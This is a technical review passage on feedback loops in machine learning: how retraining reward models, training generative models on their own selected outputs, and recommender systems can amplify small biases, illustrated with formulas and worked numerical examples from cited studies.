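*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy depends on the reward. The highest achievable reward changes smoothly, so if no answer's reward changes by more than 0.01, the highest reward also changes by at most 0.01. The best policy changes smoothly too, as long as one answer remains clearly the best. But prompts often have many equally good answers, and then a small change in reward can change the best policy abruptly.

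Suppose ten answers to a prompt share the highest reward, and the policy chooses among them with equal probability. If one of them gains a thousandth of a point, a policy that maximises reward alone must give that answer every time, so 90% of the probability moves to it. A gain of a millionth would have the same effect. With $m$ tied answers, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them moves $(m-1)/m$ of the probability to it.

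Xu uses this to explain why a small bonus for a format can make a model's style change abruptly. Developers may want this effect when they reward a particular format or penalise unnecessary length. But the same mathematics applies to an unintended bonus, and a spurious preference has the most influence when responses are equal in quality.

Penalties on the policy soften the jump. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices (entropy regularisation) makes the policy change in proportion to the reward, at the cost of less consistent answers. The KL penalty has a similar effect, which follows from the exact solution for one round of training. If a trait adds $\Delta$ to the reward and has frequency $p$ after training, then

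$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta} = \tau\,p(1-p)$$

The slope never exceeds $\tau/4$, so the policy no longer jumps, but it becomes more sensitive as the optimisation pressure grows. Suppose a trait appears in half of the trained policy's answers and $\Delta$ rises by 0.01. The trait's frequency rises to 55% at $\tau = 20$ and to 88% at $\tau = 200$. High pressure therefore enlarges the bias within each round and also makes the convergence condition harder to meet. Dropping the KL penalty altogether, as GLM-5's developers did for reasoning, removes this limit on sensitivity, at least in theory.

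Actual training is probably less sensitive than these figures suggest, because it stops well short of the ideal policy. At the effective pressure that Wang and colleagues measured, less than a quarter of the nominal 200, the frequency would rise to about 61% instead of 88%. A loop that fails the condition may also still settle, because the theorem covers the worst case. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, for instance, learned and gold reward moved closer together over four rounds under the most robust schedule.

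### Outside data and old data

One way to make convergence more likely is to include data that the model did not influence. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse mixtures of the form

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = \eta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + (1-\eta)\,P_t$$

where $\eta$ is the share of data that responds to the model, and $P_t$ is the distribution of outside data in round $t$. The convergence condition becomes

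$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\eta\beta}$$

If the share varies between rounds, the condition must hold for the largest $\eta$. A loop with $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 1.5$ is too sensitive for the original theorem to guarantee convergence. If half of the data come from outside, the ratio falls to 0.75 and retraining converges. With 40% outside data the ratio is 0.9, so convergence is still guaranteed but takes much longer. In RLHF, the outside data could be comparisons between human-written answers, or between answers from unrelated models in which the suspicious trait varies.

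Outside data help only if they are reasonably steady. When $P_t$ changes, the stable model changes too, and retraining has to keep up with it. Lee and Zrnic simulated a lender whose data combined applicants who adjust their finances to get better credit scores with a second population that does not respond to the model. Keeping the second population's share high for longer brought the lender's model closer to the stable model's performance when that population stayed the same, but moved it further away when they redrew the population at random every round. Frequent changes of annotators or judging instructions could similarly unsettle a reward model.

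Keeping old data is another option. In the congestion example, suppose the developers fit each model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest. The predictions are then 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half instead of swinging between 0 and 1.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result. If the loss is strongly convex with bounded slopes, retraining on the full history and then choosing at random among all the models so far is approximately stable, no matter how the data respond to the models. The remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. Stability can't be guaranteed for a single model, because a stable one may not exist. Above the threshold of the original theorem, finding one is PPAD-hard, which means no efficient general method is known or expected.

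For RLHF, this is a theoretical reason to keep the older comparisons when refitting the reward model. The full guarantee is less practical, because developers would have to choose at random among the reward models from all rounds, each with its own policy. It also does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Like the original theorem, it guarantees only stability, so the pooled models may settle on a preference that nobody wants.

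### Stable signals

The results so far describe whether retraining settles but give little information about where it settles. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives an exact answer for a simpler kind of feedback, which can be of any strength.

Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the quality of the video and partly on the prediction itself, because the platform displays videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently. Let $f_t(x)$ be the prediction for item $x$ in round $t$. The average outcome is then

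$$s(x) + \varphi f_t(x)$$

The stable signal $s(x)$ is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The feedback strength $\varphi$ is the fraction of the last prediction that returns in the new data.

The platform fits the next model by minimising squared error plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the reward gap $\Delta$.) For a single item, it must choose the number $a$ that minimises $(a - s - \varphi f_t)^2 + \delta a^2$, leaving out a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

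$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \varphi f_t}{1+\delta}$$

If the prediction no longer changes, both sides contain the same $f$, and solving for it gives the stable point:

$$f_\infty = \frac{s}{1+\delta-\varphi}$$

Every round multiplies the distance to this point by $\varphi/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges exactly when $|\varphi| < 1+\delta$.

Without a penalty, feedback $\varphi$ between 0 and 1 makes the prediction approach its stable value from one side. At $\varphi = 1$ the prediction grows by $s$ every round without limit, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Negative feedback, as when judges tire of a trait, makes the prediction overshoot. With $s = 1$ and $\varphi = -0.5$, it goes 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settles at about 0.67. When $\varphi$ is below −1, the swings get larger every round.

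Here the penalty $\delta$ is useful because it weakens the feedback. The usual purpose of such penalties is to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but these data are unlimited and contain none. For any positive $\varphi$, a $\delta$ greater than $\varphi - 1$ guarantees convergence. With $s = 1$ and $\varphi = 3$, predictions grow without bound if there is no penalty, but with $\delta = 6$ they settle at 0.25.

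The penalty changes the size of the predictions but not their ranking, provided the feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on quality. Retraining still eventually ranks the items by quality, because the predictions settle at $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ times the quality. This is a hopeful result for recommender systems, and Hardt extends it to language models trained on mixtures of real and generated text.

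The recursion also applies to the kind of loss used for reward models. If the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome equal $s + \varphi f_t$, then fitting the next model by unpenalized logistic regression gives $f_{t+1} = s + \varphi f_t$. The Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two rewards. For a single trait, $f_t$ can therefore stand for the reward gap $\Delta$ in round $t$, $s$ for the judges' own preference, and $\varphi$ for how strongly the previous reward model influences their verdicts. This influence could arise if judges get used to a style that the policy has learned, or if the developers use a judge model trained on the policy's answers.

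### A small bias that grows as large as quality

Hardt also allows feedback to differ between items, which can change the ranking. In an example with two traits and invented numbers, quality has a signal of 1 and no feedback, perhaps because judges check it against facts. Length has a signal of 0.1 but a feedback strength of 0.9, because judges come to expect answers as long as the ones they have been reading. Both rewards start at zero.

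| Round | Quality, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Quality, $\delta = 1$ | Length, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Without a penalty, the reward for length grows tenfold, from 0.1 to $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, which is as high as the reward for quality. The same arithmetic recovered a weak quality signal on the video platform. At $\tau = 4$, training a policy against the first reward model multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 1.5, while training against the final one multiplies them by 55.

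With $\delta = 1$, length ends at $0.1/(2-0.9) \approx 0.09$ and quality at 0.5. The penalty halves the reward for quality but cuts the reward for length by a factor of eleven. Developers could double all rewards afterwards, or equivalently double $\tau$, to restore the influence of quality. The reward for length would then be 0.18, which is still more than the judges' preference of 0.1 but far less than the 1 it reaches without the penalty.

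The final size of a bias is very sensitive to the feedback strength $\varphi$. Without a penalty, the bias ends up $1/(1-\varphi)$ times its original size, which is a factor of 2 at $\varphi = 0.5$, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. A tiny bias in the first reward model can therefore be the one to worry about if its feedback is strong.

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate $\varphi$. Without a penalty, $\varphi$ is the ratio of one round's change to the previous round's change. In the example, the reward for length goes from 0.100 to 0.190 to 0.271. The changes are 0.090 and 0.081, so the ratio is 0.9, and a developer could forecast the final value of 1 after three rounds. However, a small measurement error can change this forecast a lot. If the second measurement were 0.200 instead of 0.190, the same calculation would predict about 0.44. The forecast also fails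 if the judges' own preferences or the feedback strength change in the meantime.

Another method in Hardt's paper rescales the whole predictor to a fixed size after every round. If feedback is positive and equally strong in every direction, rescaling recovers the direction of the stable signal from any starting point except the exact opposite of the signal, no matter how strong the feedback is. It is less effective when feedback is stronger in some directions than in others. In the two-trait example, rescaling leaves the reward for length at about half the reward for quality, compared with a tenth in the judges' own preferences.

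The reward for one trait can also raise the later signal for another, which Hardt's general result captures by replacing $\varphi$ with a matrix. Suppose headers and length each get back half of their own reward in the next round, plus 0.6 of the other's. Either trait alone would settle, but together they grow by about 10% a round without limit, because the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1.1. An audit that measures each trait's feedback separately would miss this growth.

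### What this implies for judges and reward models

Hardt's recursion holds even if the model changes which items appear in the data. The proof derives the best prediction for each item separately, so an item that appears more often gets more weight, but its best prediction does not change. The only requirement is that every kind of item still appears.

This suggests an inference about RLHF that goes beyond Hardt's paper. Suppose the judges' standards are fixed and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them. Then new policies may change which answers the judges see, but this alone does not change the ideal reward for any answer. For a bias to compound through the reward model, at least one further condition must hold:

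- The judges' verdicts respond to the model, as in the two-trait example.
- The reward model is too simple to fit the verdicts. Suppose judges like answers of about 300 words, but the reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Trained on short answers, it favours length, and strong optimisation produces very long answers. Trained on those, it favours brevity, and the loop swings back and forth like the congestion forecast. Keeping both sets of comparisons would reduce the swings.
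- The data are too scarce, as when answers without headers disappear from the comparisons.

These conditions apply only to the reward model. A trait can still compound through the policy itself.

In the equations, the stable signal is any part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. Hardt describes it as something like the intrinsic quality of an item, but a bias that judges already hold fits the definition equally well. If judges pick the longer answer 55 times in 100, their bias adds the same 0.2 to its reward in every round. With no feedback, the reward gap stays at 0.2 however often developers retrain, and with $\varphi = 0.5$ it doubles to 0.4.

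An accidental preference in the first reward model behaves differently, because no signal renews it. With fresh and plentiful judgements, it disappears after one round if there is no feedback, and even at $\varphi = 0.9$ it halves about every seven rounds. Repeated retraining can therefore remove a reward model's mistakes but not its judges' biases. More rounds with the same judges will only measure their bias more precisely, so removing that bias requires different judges, different instructions or an independent check on the answers.

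## What happens when models are trained on their own selected outputs

A trait can compound even if the reward never changes, because one model's output often becomes training data for the next, usually after some selection. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, consists of these enlarged pictures. A model trained on it learns to imitate the pictures users chose, so their preferences shape the model even without reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling works the same way for language models, except that a reward model or an automatic check selects the outputs.

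### How selection multiplies a trait

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe this loop with a short recursion. In each round the current model $\pi_t$ produces $K$ candidates, and a user picks one of them with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r(y)}$. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Here $\tau$ measures how reliably users pick the higher-scoring candidate. If the next model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, then

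$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}\sim\pi_t}\left[\frac{K\,e^{\tau r(y)}}{e^{\tau r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{\tau r(y_i)}}\right]$$

The factor $H_t(y)$ is $K$ times the probability that $y$ wins against $K-1$ other randomly sampled answers. An answer that wins with probability $1/K$ has a factor of 1 and stays equally common. No answer can become more than $K$ times as common in one round.

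As $K$ grows, $H_t(y)$ approaches $e^{\tau r(y)}$ divided by its average, which is the exponential reweighting from one round of RLHF. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that $t$ rounds of selection give the same model as a single round of RLHF at $t$ times the pressure. Each new generation therefore has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty in that single round.

In the earlier example, the trait appears in 10% of answers and $\tau\Delta = 0.2$, so each round multiplies its odds by 1.22. The trait appears in 45% of answers after ten rounds and 86% after twenty. No single round looks alarming, because the frequency never rises by more than five percentage points in a round.

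The trait grows more slowly when there are fewer candidates. Choosing between two answers multiplies its odds by about 1.10 each round, and choosing among four, as on Midjourney, by about 1.16. With two candidates, the trait would reach about 44% after twenty rounds instead of 86%. These figures assume that users choose somewhat randomly. A filter that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate can favour the trait much more strongly, and its effect keeps growing as candidates are added.

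Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the loop uses only selected output, it ends with a model that produces only the first model's highest-scoring answers, in their original proportions. The average of $e^{r}$ rises every round by an amount that depends on how much the scores still vary, and the process stops only when all remaining answers have the same score.

The effect of repeated selection depends on the type of score. Suppose a filter keeps every answer that passes a test, and 60% of answers with the trait pass, compared with 50% of the others. The share of answers with the trait rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first round. In the ideal case, every answer now passes, so further rounds on the same prompts change nothing. A graded score still separates good answers from slightly better ones, so a small bonus for the trait can keep increasing its share until every answer has it.

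Ferbach and colleagues started with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. Each round, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When they rewarded images that a classifier recognised as planes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. They then rewarded images for the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. Because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, the class proportions became more and more uneven. A model can therefore develop a spurious preference when its reward comes from a judge that is more confident about some kinds of answer.

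### When nobody selects

Without selection, all the factors $H_t(y)$ are 1. Hardt points out that, in the ideal case, a model trained on unlimited samples of its own output does not change. A habit found in 10% of answers stays at 10% in every later generation.

Real training sets are finite, so a trait's frequency can change by chance. If each model learns from only 100 of its predecessor's answers, a trait that the predecessor shows 10% of the time will typically appear in between 7 and 13 of them. The next model starts from the frequency in that sample. After enough rounds, the trait disappears in about 90% of runs and appears in every answer in the rest. The average frequency across many runs is still 10%, but each run has lost its variety. Larger samples slow the process in proportion to their size.

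In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, an early study, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) tested what happens when language models are trained on their own outputs. They used logical expressions because a program can check whether these are correct. Over successive generations, the outputs remained correct but became less diverse, and the rate of decline depended on the share of generated data in the training set. Adding fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it.

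The way a model produces its answers can also act as a hidden form of selection. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. Two thirds of the training labels say "nurse". A model that always gives the most probable label will label all of these women nurses, and if users post the labelled photos online, the next training set will contain a larger share of "nurse" labels than the first. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned will keep the share at two thirds.

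Language models can also either sample an answer or search for the most probable one. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained a language model on a mixture of human text and its own continuations of prompts that tend to provoke toxic language. Toxicity and repetition increased, but much less when the model sampled its text than when it used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation. Searching for the most probable answer favours whatever is already common, so it would probably make a habit that appears in 60% of answers more common and one that appears in 10% rarer.

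### How much reference data is enough

Most training sets also contain reference data, such as fresh human writing. Let $\eta$ be the share of model-generated data, $p_{\text{data}}$ the frequency of the trait in the reference data, and $c$ the number by which selection multiplies the trait's odds. The trait's frequency in the next model is then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{data}} + \eta\,\frac{c\,p_t}{1 - p_t + c\,p_t}$$

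The table shows results for $c = 1.22$. In the first three columns of results, the trait starts at 10% and appears in 10% of the reference data. In the last column, both figures are 0.1%.

| Generated share $\eta$ | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit | Limit for a rare trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 30% | 45% | 54% | 45% |
| 80% | 21% | 25% | 26% | 0.8% |
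| 50% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0.13% |

The bias hardly grows when half the data is reference data, but when only one tenth is, the bias eventually affects more than half of all answers. The difference is largest for the rare trait, which ends at 0.8% in one row and 45% in the next.

While a trait is rare, selection multiplies its frequency by almost exactly $c$. Generated data make up a fraction $\eta$ of the next training set, so they contribute $\eta c$ times the trait's previous frequency. If $\eta c$ is below 1, the trait settles close to its frequency in the reference data, and it would die out without new examples from that data. If $\eta c$ is above 1, the trait grows until it is common enough for its growth to slow. At $c = 1.22$, the threshold $\eta c = 1$ is reached when 82% of the training data is generated.

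Above the threshold, removing every example of the trait from the reference data would only reduce the 54% in the table to 45%. Below the threshold, it would reduce the 26% at a generated share of 80% to zero. However, growth just above the threshold is slow. At a generated share of 90%, a trait that starts at 0.1% needs more than forty rounds to reach 10%, and by then the developers may have changed the reward or the data.

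Stronger selection lowers the threshold for the generated share. The share must stay below 50% if each round doubles the odds of a trait, and below 2% if each round multiplies them by 55.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a guarantee that fits this picture. If the generated share is below $1/K$, the KL divergence of the model from the reference data never exceeds

$$\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-K\eta}$$

Selection among $K$ candidates can make an answer at most $K$ times as common, so no answer can cross the threshold in this range. For pairs and 25% generated data, the limit is about 0.4 nats. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with one third generated images and two thirds real ones, the ten classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward still rose before levelling off, so the real images preserved variety and some of the benefit of selection.

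Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit that does not depend on the type of trait. Suppose that training and generation together can change a trait's frequency by at most $b$ in one round, whatever the training data. Then the trait's frequency in the model's output never differs from that in human data by more than

$$\frac{b}{1-\eta}$$

In the running example, selection with $c = 1.22$ can change a frequency by at most 5 percentage points per round. The formula then limits the excess among the selected answers to 10 points when half the data is reference data, and to 50 points when one tenth is. The actual excess is about 5 points with half and 49 points with one tenth, so the limit can be very close to the actual excess.

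For any fixed reward and any positive share of reference data, this two-type example has exactly one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from every starting point. These properties alone give developers little reason for reassurance, because the equilibrium at 54% is as unique and stable as the one at 12%.

### How fast reference data remove an old bias

Unlike a bias that selection renews every round, an accidental habit of the first model can fade. Hardt calculates how quickly this happens when nobody selects the generated data. If generated data makes up a constant share $\eta$ of the training data, each round multiplies the difference between the model and the reference data by $\eta$. Suppose a trait appears in 30% of the first model's answers and 10% of the reference data. If half the training data is reference data, the trait falls to 10.6% in five rounds. If only a tenth is, the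 trait takes twenty rounds to fall to 12.4%.

The old habit eventually vanishes even if the share of fresh data shrinks over time, as long as it shrinks slowly enough that the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the share halves every round instead, 29% of the original difference remains forever, and the trait in the example never falls below about 16%.

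Many developers add new data to a growing pool and never discard the old. Hardt shows that the difference then shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds $t$:

$$t^{-(1-\eta)}$$

Here $1-\eta$ is the fraction of the data added each round that is fresh. When that fraction is one tenth, halving the difference takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. If the developers discarded the old generated data and trained only on the latest mixture, the difference would halve in seven rounds. This qualifies the earlier advice to keep old comparisons, because old generated text preserves the habits of the models that produced it, even though old human judgements help to stabilise a reward model.

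A large pool of training data slows the growth of a bias. Suppose the pool starts with one batch in which 10% of answers show the trait, and each round adds an equal batch of selected answers and no fresh data. After twenty rounds, the trait reaches only 16%, compared with 86% if each model trains only on the latest selected answers. The trait still keeps growing toward 100%, but it grows more slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool.

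### When users' tastes follow the model

So far the reward has been fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let it change as users get used to what the model produces. They describe each output by a list of features $f(y)$, such as its tone or topic, and users' tastes by a list of weights $w_t$. The reward is the match between the two, $r_t(y) = w_t \cdot f(y)$. After each round, tastes move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's output:

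$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{t+1}}[f(y)]$$

An early lead can now sustain itself. Suppose answers are either formal or chatty, half of the reference data are of each kind, and users' liking for a style matches its share of what they have been reading. If 51% of the first model's answers are formal, users slightly prefer formal answers and select more of them, which shifts both the next model and their own tastes further. Working through these equations with many candidates, an even split is stable only if

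$$\eta\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{2}\right) < 1$$

At $\tau = 1$, the generated share must therefore be below two thirds for the styles to return to an even split, as they do with 50% generated data. With 80%, formal answers start at 51% and end up at 81%, and chatty answers would do the same if they had started at 51%. With generated data only, the style that starts ahead takes over completely. In all these cases the reference data are balanced, and nobody preferred either style for its own sake.

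Wei and colleagues prove weaker results in the general case. When the training data is all generated, any single output can be the end state, with tastes that match it. They prove that an output locks in if it already makes up at least three quarters of what the model produces and tastes are also close to it. When generated data is mixed with other data, they give a sufficient but very strict condition for there to be only one equilibrium, reached from every starting point. The condition never holds when more than a sixth of the data is generated, and at the $\tau = 5$ used in their experiments, it would require a generated share below about one in ten billion.

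In the experiments, much less reference data can be enough. Wei and colleagues retrained an image model on CIFAR-10 for twenty rounds, starting with users who liked only airplanes. With only generated data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When the users initially liked cats, cats became dominant instead. Using half reference data limited airplanes to about 50%, and with 90% reference data the ten classes stayed nearly equal whichever class the users had liked at first. A second type of image model shifted more slowly, reaching 58–59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs.

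These runs are better evidence about selection than about changing tastes. The users began with an extreme preference, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ their tastes could move at most 18% of the way to a new position in twenty rounds. When Wei and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, because tastes first moved towards the mixed output users saw. The changing tastes reinforced the shift to airplanes only after airplanes had become common.

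Growth was also far slower than the formula predicts. At $\tau = 5$ with unlimited candidates, the share of airplanes should rise from 10% to 94% in one round. One likely reason for the slower growth is that the researchers selected 5,000 of 10,000 candidates each round. If they used no image twice, the share could at most double per round.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and short news texts on four topics. When the experiment started with users who liked sports and used only generated data, sports made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. But GPT-2 followed the theory less closely than the image models did. Each topic's share of the output fluctuated from round to round, and the shares were uneven even when the model trained only on balanced reference data. For text, the experiment is therefore better evidence of the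 effect's direction than of its size.

The composition of the reference data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the images, although the users liked airplanes. When half of the data was reference data with equal classes, these four fell short, at between 5.9% and 7.7%. When only a third was reference data, but almost all of it came from the four classes, they met the target, at between 8.4% and 11.3%. Developers could counter a spurious preference in the same way, by choosing reference data in which the trait is rarer than they want it to be in the model. As the threshold shows, this works much better when selection is weak or the generated share is moderate.

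Users may also disagree with one another. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that the majority's reward is still guaranteed to rise if a minority's reward is positively correlated with it, but not if the correlation is negative, even if developers add real data.

### Models that train on each other

Developers often train on text from other companies' models as well as their own. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's output in addition to their own. With a single model, more selection by its users leads to output they like better. With two models, more selection can lead to output they like less, because its effects pass into the other model and are altered before they return in that model's output.

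The paper's numerical example has feedback so strong that retraining would move away from the stable point instead of reaching it, but weaker feedback can produce the same reversal. Suppose users of model A select answers that are more helpful but also shorter, which adds 1 to helpfulness and subtracts 1 from length in each round. Model B trains on A's answers, and A then trains on B's. This loop returns half of the change in length to A and lowers A's helpfulness by 0.9 points for every point of length lost. Length settles at −2, and helpfulness at $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. Model A ends up less helpful than it would have been without the users' selection, even though they chose the more helpful answer every time.

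Zhang and colleagues trained two image models, one for users who like warm colours and one for users who like cool colours. Each model trained on half real images and half selected ones. The researchers then added more selected images for the warm-colour model, raising their share to 60%. This improved the model's score with its own users when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model. The score fell in a setting where more of the generated data came from the other model, because many of the added images reflected the tastes of users who like cool colours.

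The evidence for text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also paired two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, and trained each only on data from the other. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, probably because the exchanged texts were so unlike the test texts. However, they cite a result by Wang, Cai and co-authors (2026) that retraining language models on generated data can amplify a preference bias when the models' deployment also affects the data.

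*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of models but leaves out selection. Stability depends on whether data flow in a cycle. If model A supplies data to B and B to C, a disturbance in A passes down the chain and ends at C. If C also supplies data to A, the disturbance returns, and it can grow when the amplification along the whole cycle exceeds the losses. A single model that reuses its own output is the shortest cycle, but a developer who never trains on its own model's text may still be part of a longer one.

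Models that train on a shared pool of generated text become more alike, even when each has its own source of real data. This weakens one remedy for a biased loop, which is to bring in answers from unrelated models. If those models have learned from the same pool, their answers may already contain the habit developers want to remove.

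## What feedback loops in recommender systems show

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or songs a platform shows each user. Users mostly click on what the system shows them, and the platform trains the next version on those clicks. This is a standard case of performative prediction, and researchers have studied it much more closely than the same loop in language models. Platforms retrain often and record every click, and a few companies have run experiments on about a million users.

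### Exposure bias and popularity bias

Most platforms learn from clicks, plays and purchases. These records show what users chose but not what they disliked, so the system has to treat some missing clicks as a lack of interest. But a user who did not click on an item may never have seen it. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) call this error exposure bias.

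Suppose two videos are equally good, and one in ten people who see either video clicks on it. If the platform displays the first video 900 times and the second 100 times, they receive 90 clicks and 10 clicks. A model that counts clicks will rate the first nine times as highly. Dividing each video's clicks by its share of the displays corrects this, because 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both equal 100. But the correction is unreliable for videos that the platform rarely displays, because each click then gets a large weight, and it is impossible for videos that nobody sees.

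Exposure bias alone can leave an imbalance unchanged. If the next version displays the two videos in proportion to their clicks, they again receive about 90% and 10%. The imbalance grows when the system also has popularity bias, which Chen and colleagues define as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. As an artificial example, suppose the platform displays videos in proportion to the square of their latest clicks. A video that starts with 60% of the clicks then gets 69%, 84% and 96% in the next three rounds, although its rival is just as good.

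Real systems overshoot for less artificial reasons. A model trained mostly on popular items tends to score them too highly and to treat unpopular ones as unwanted. Users also click on whatever is at the top of a list, partly because they trust the ranking. Hardt's result that retraining eventually ranks items by quality holds only if every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. This condition fails when a recommender shows only the items it scores highest.

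### Users with fixed tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items appear in each interval, and each user picks one item, weighing its expected value against its position in the recommended list. A user picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks about six times as valuable. The paper compares four common types of recommender with a random list and with an ideal list based on the users' true tastes.

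They trained each recommender in two ways. The first was to train it once, on 50 intervals without recommendations, and then run it unchanged for another 50. The second was to train it on 10 such intervals and then retrain it after each of the next 90. To measure how alike users had become, they paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen.

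After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal list, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal list did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in the value users got from their choices. Users who got less value generally resembled their partners more.

The comparison does not isolate the number of rounds, because the retrained systems also started with only a fifth as much data collected before any recommendations were made. Still, when Chaney and colleagues ran a preliminary test that weighted the data to correct for the recommender's influence, users got more value and became less alike, which suggests that the influenced data were part of the problem.

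### Exploration and a growing catalogue

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates one user whose tastes change. The user's interest in each item is a number that starts between −1 and 1. At an interest of 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, and at −1, 27%. For some items, a click raises interest by a step of up to 0.01, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. With the largest step, showing the user an item at an interest of 1 therefore raises interest by 0.0046 on average, and this increase gets larger as interest grows. For other items the effects are reversed, so the user tires of them after clicking.

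Jiang and colleagues prove that interest that reinforces itself in this way eventually becomes extreme for any item the system never stops displaying. In their simulation, which displayed 5 of 100 items at a time, every recommender except random choice soon showed only the five most strongly self-reinforcing items. A recommender given the user's exact interests made them extreme faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks. Such a loop can therefore occur even when the model is accurate, and better predictions can speed it up.

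The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing items whose appeal is still uncertain, but it doesn't always help. Adding a little random noise to the all-knowing recommender's ranking made interests extreme sooner, because the noise helped the recommender find the most self-reinforcing items. Only more noise slowed the process.

Exploration limits the drift in users' interests better when the catalogue grows. A platform can prevent runaway interest by limiting how often it displays each item, but then it must keep adding new ones. If it shows five items at each step and displays each item at most 100 times, it needs one new item every 20 steps. In runs of 10,000 steps, an algorithm that always tries new items first almost stopped the drift even when the catalogue grew only with the square root of time. A second algorithm, which explores less, needed the catalogue to grow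 in proportion to time. The all-knowing recommender did not prevent the drift at any growth rate because it never had to explore.

Tests on live platforms support exploration, but they measure its benefits to the platform, not its effect on users' tastes. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a three-month study on a short-video service with billions of users. Exploration gave new and rarely seen videos more exposure, and the resulting change in the available videos improved users' long-term experience. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a system that explores new videos on at most 2% of traffic and uses what it learns for everyone else. Over several weeks, it raised the number of daily users by 0.04%, which is a small gain, but this number is hard to increase.

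### Popularity over twenty rounds

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated which of its suggestions users would accept, and added those films to the users' records. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. The share of films recommended to at least one user also fell.

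Their explanation is a simple calculation. Suppose the data contain $n$ ratings, and the recommended films are more popular than the average film in the data by an amount $g$. Adding $k$ accepted recommendations raises the average popularity in the data by

$$\frac{k\,g}{n+k}$$

With a million old ratings and 10,000 new ones, the average moves about 1% of the way towards the recommendations. A large archive slows the growth, as it does when models train on their own text. But the average keeps rising as long as $g$ stays positive, which is assumed here without proof.

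The loop affected women more than men. Women were 28% of the users and supplied a quarter of the ratings. The mix of genres in their records moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's records did, and it moved towards the initial average for all users, which men dominated. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves.

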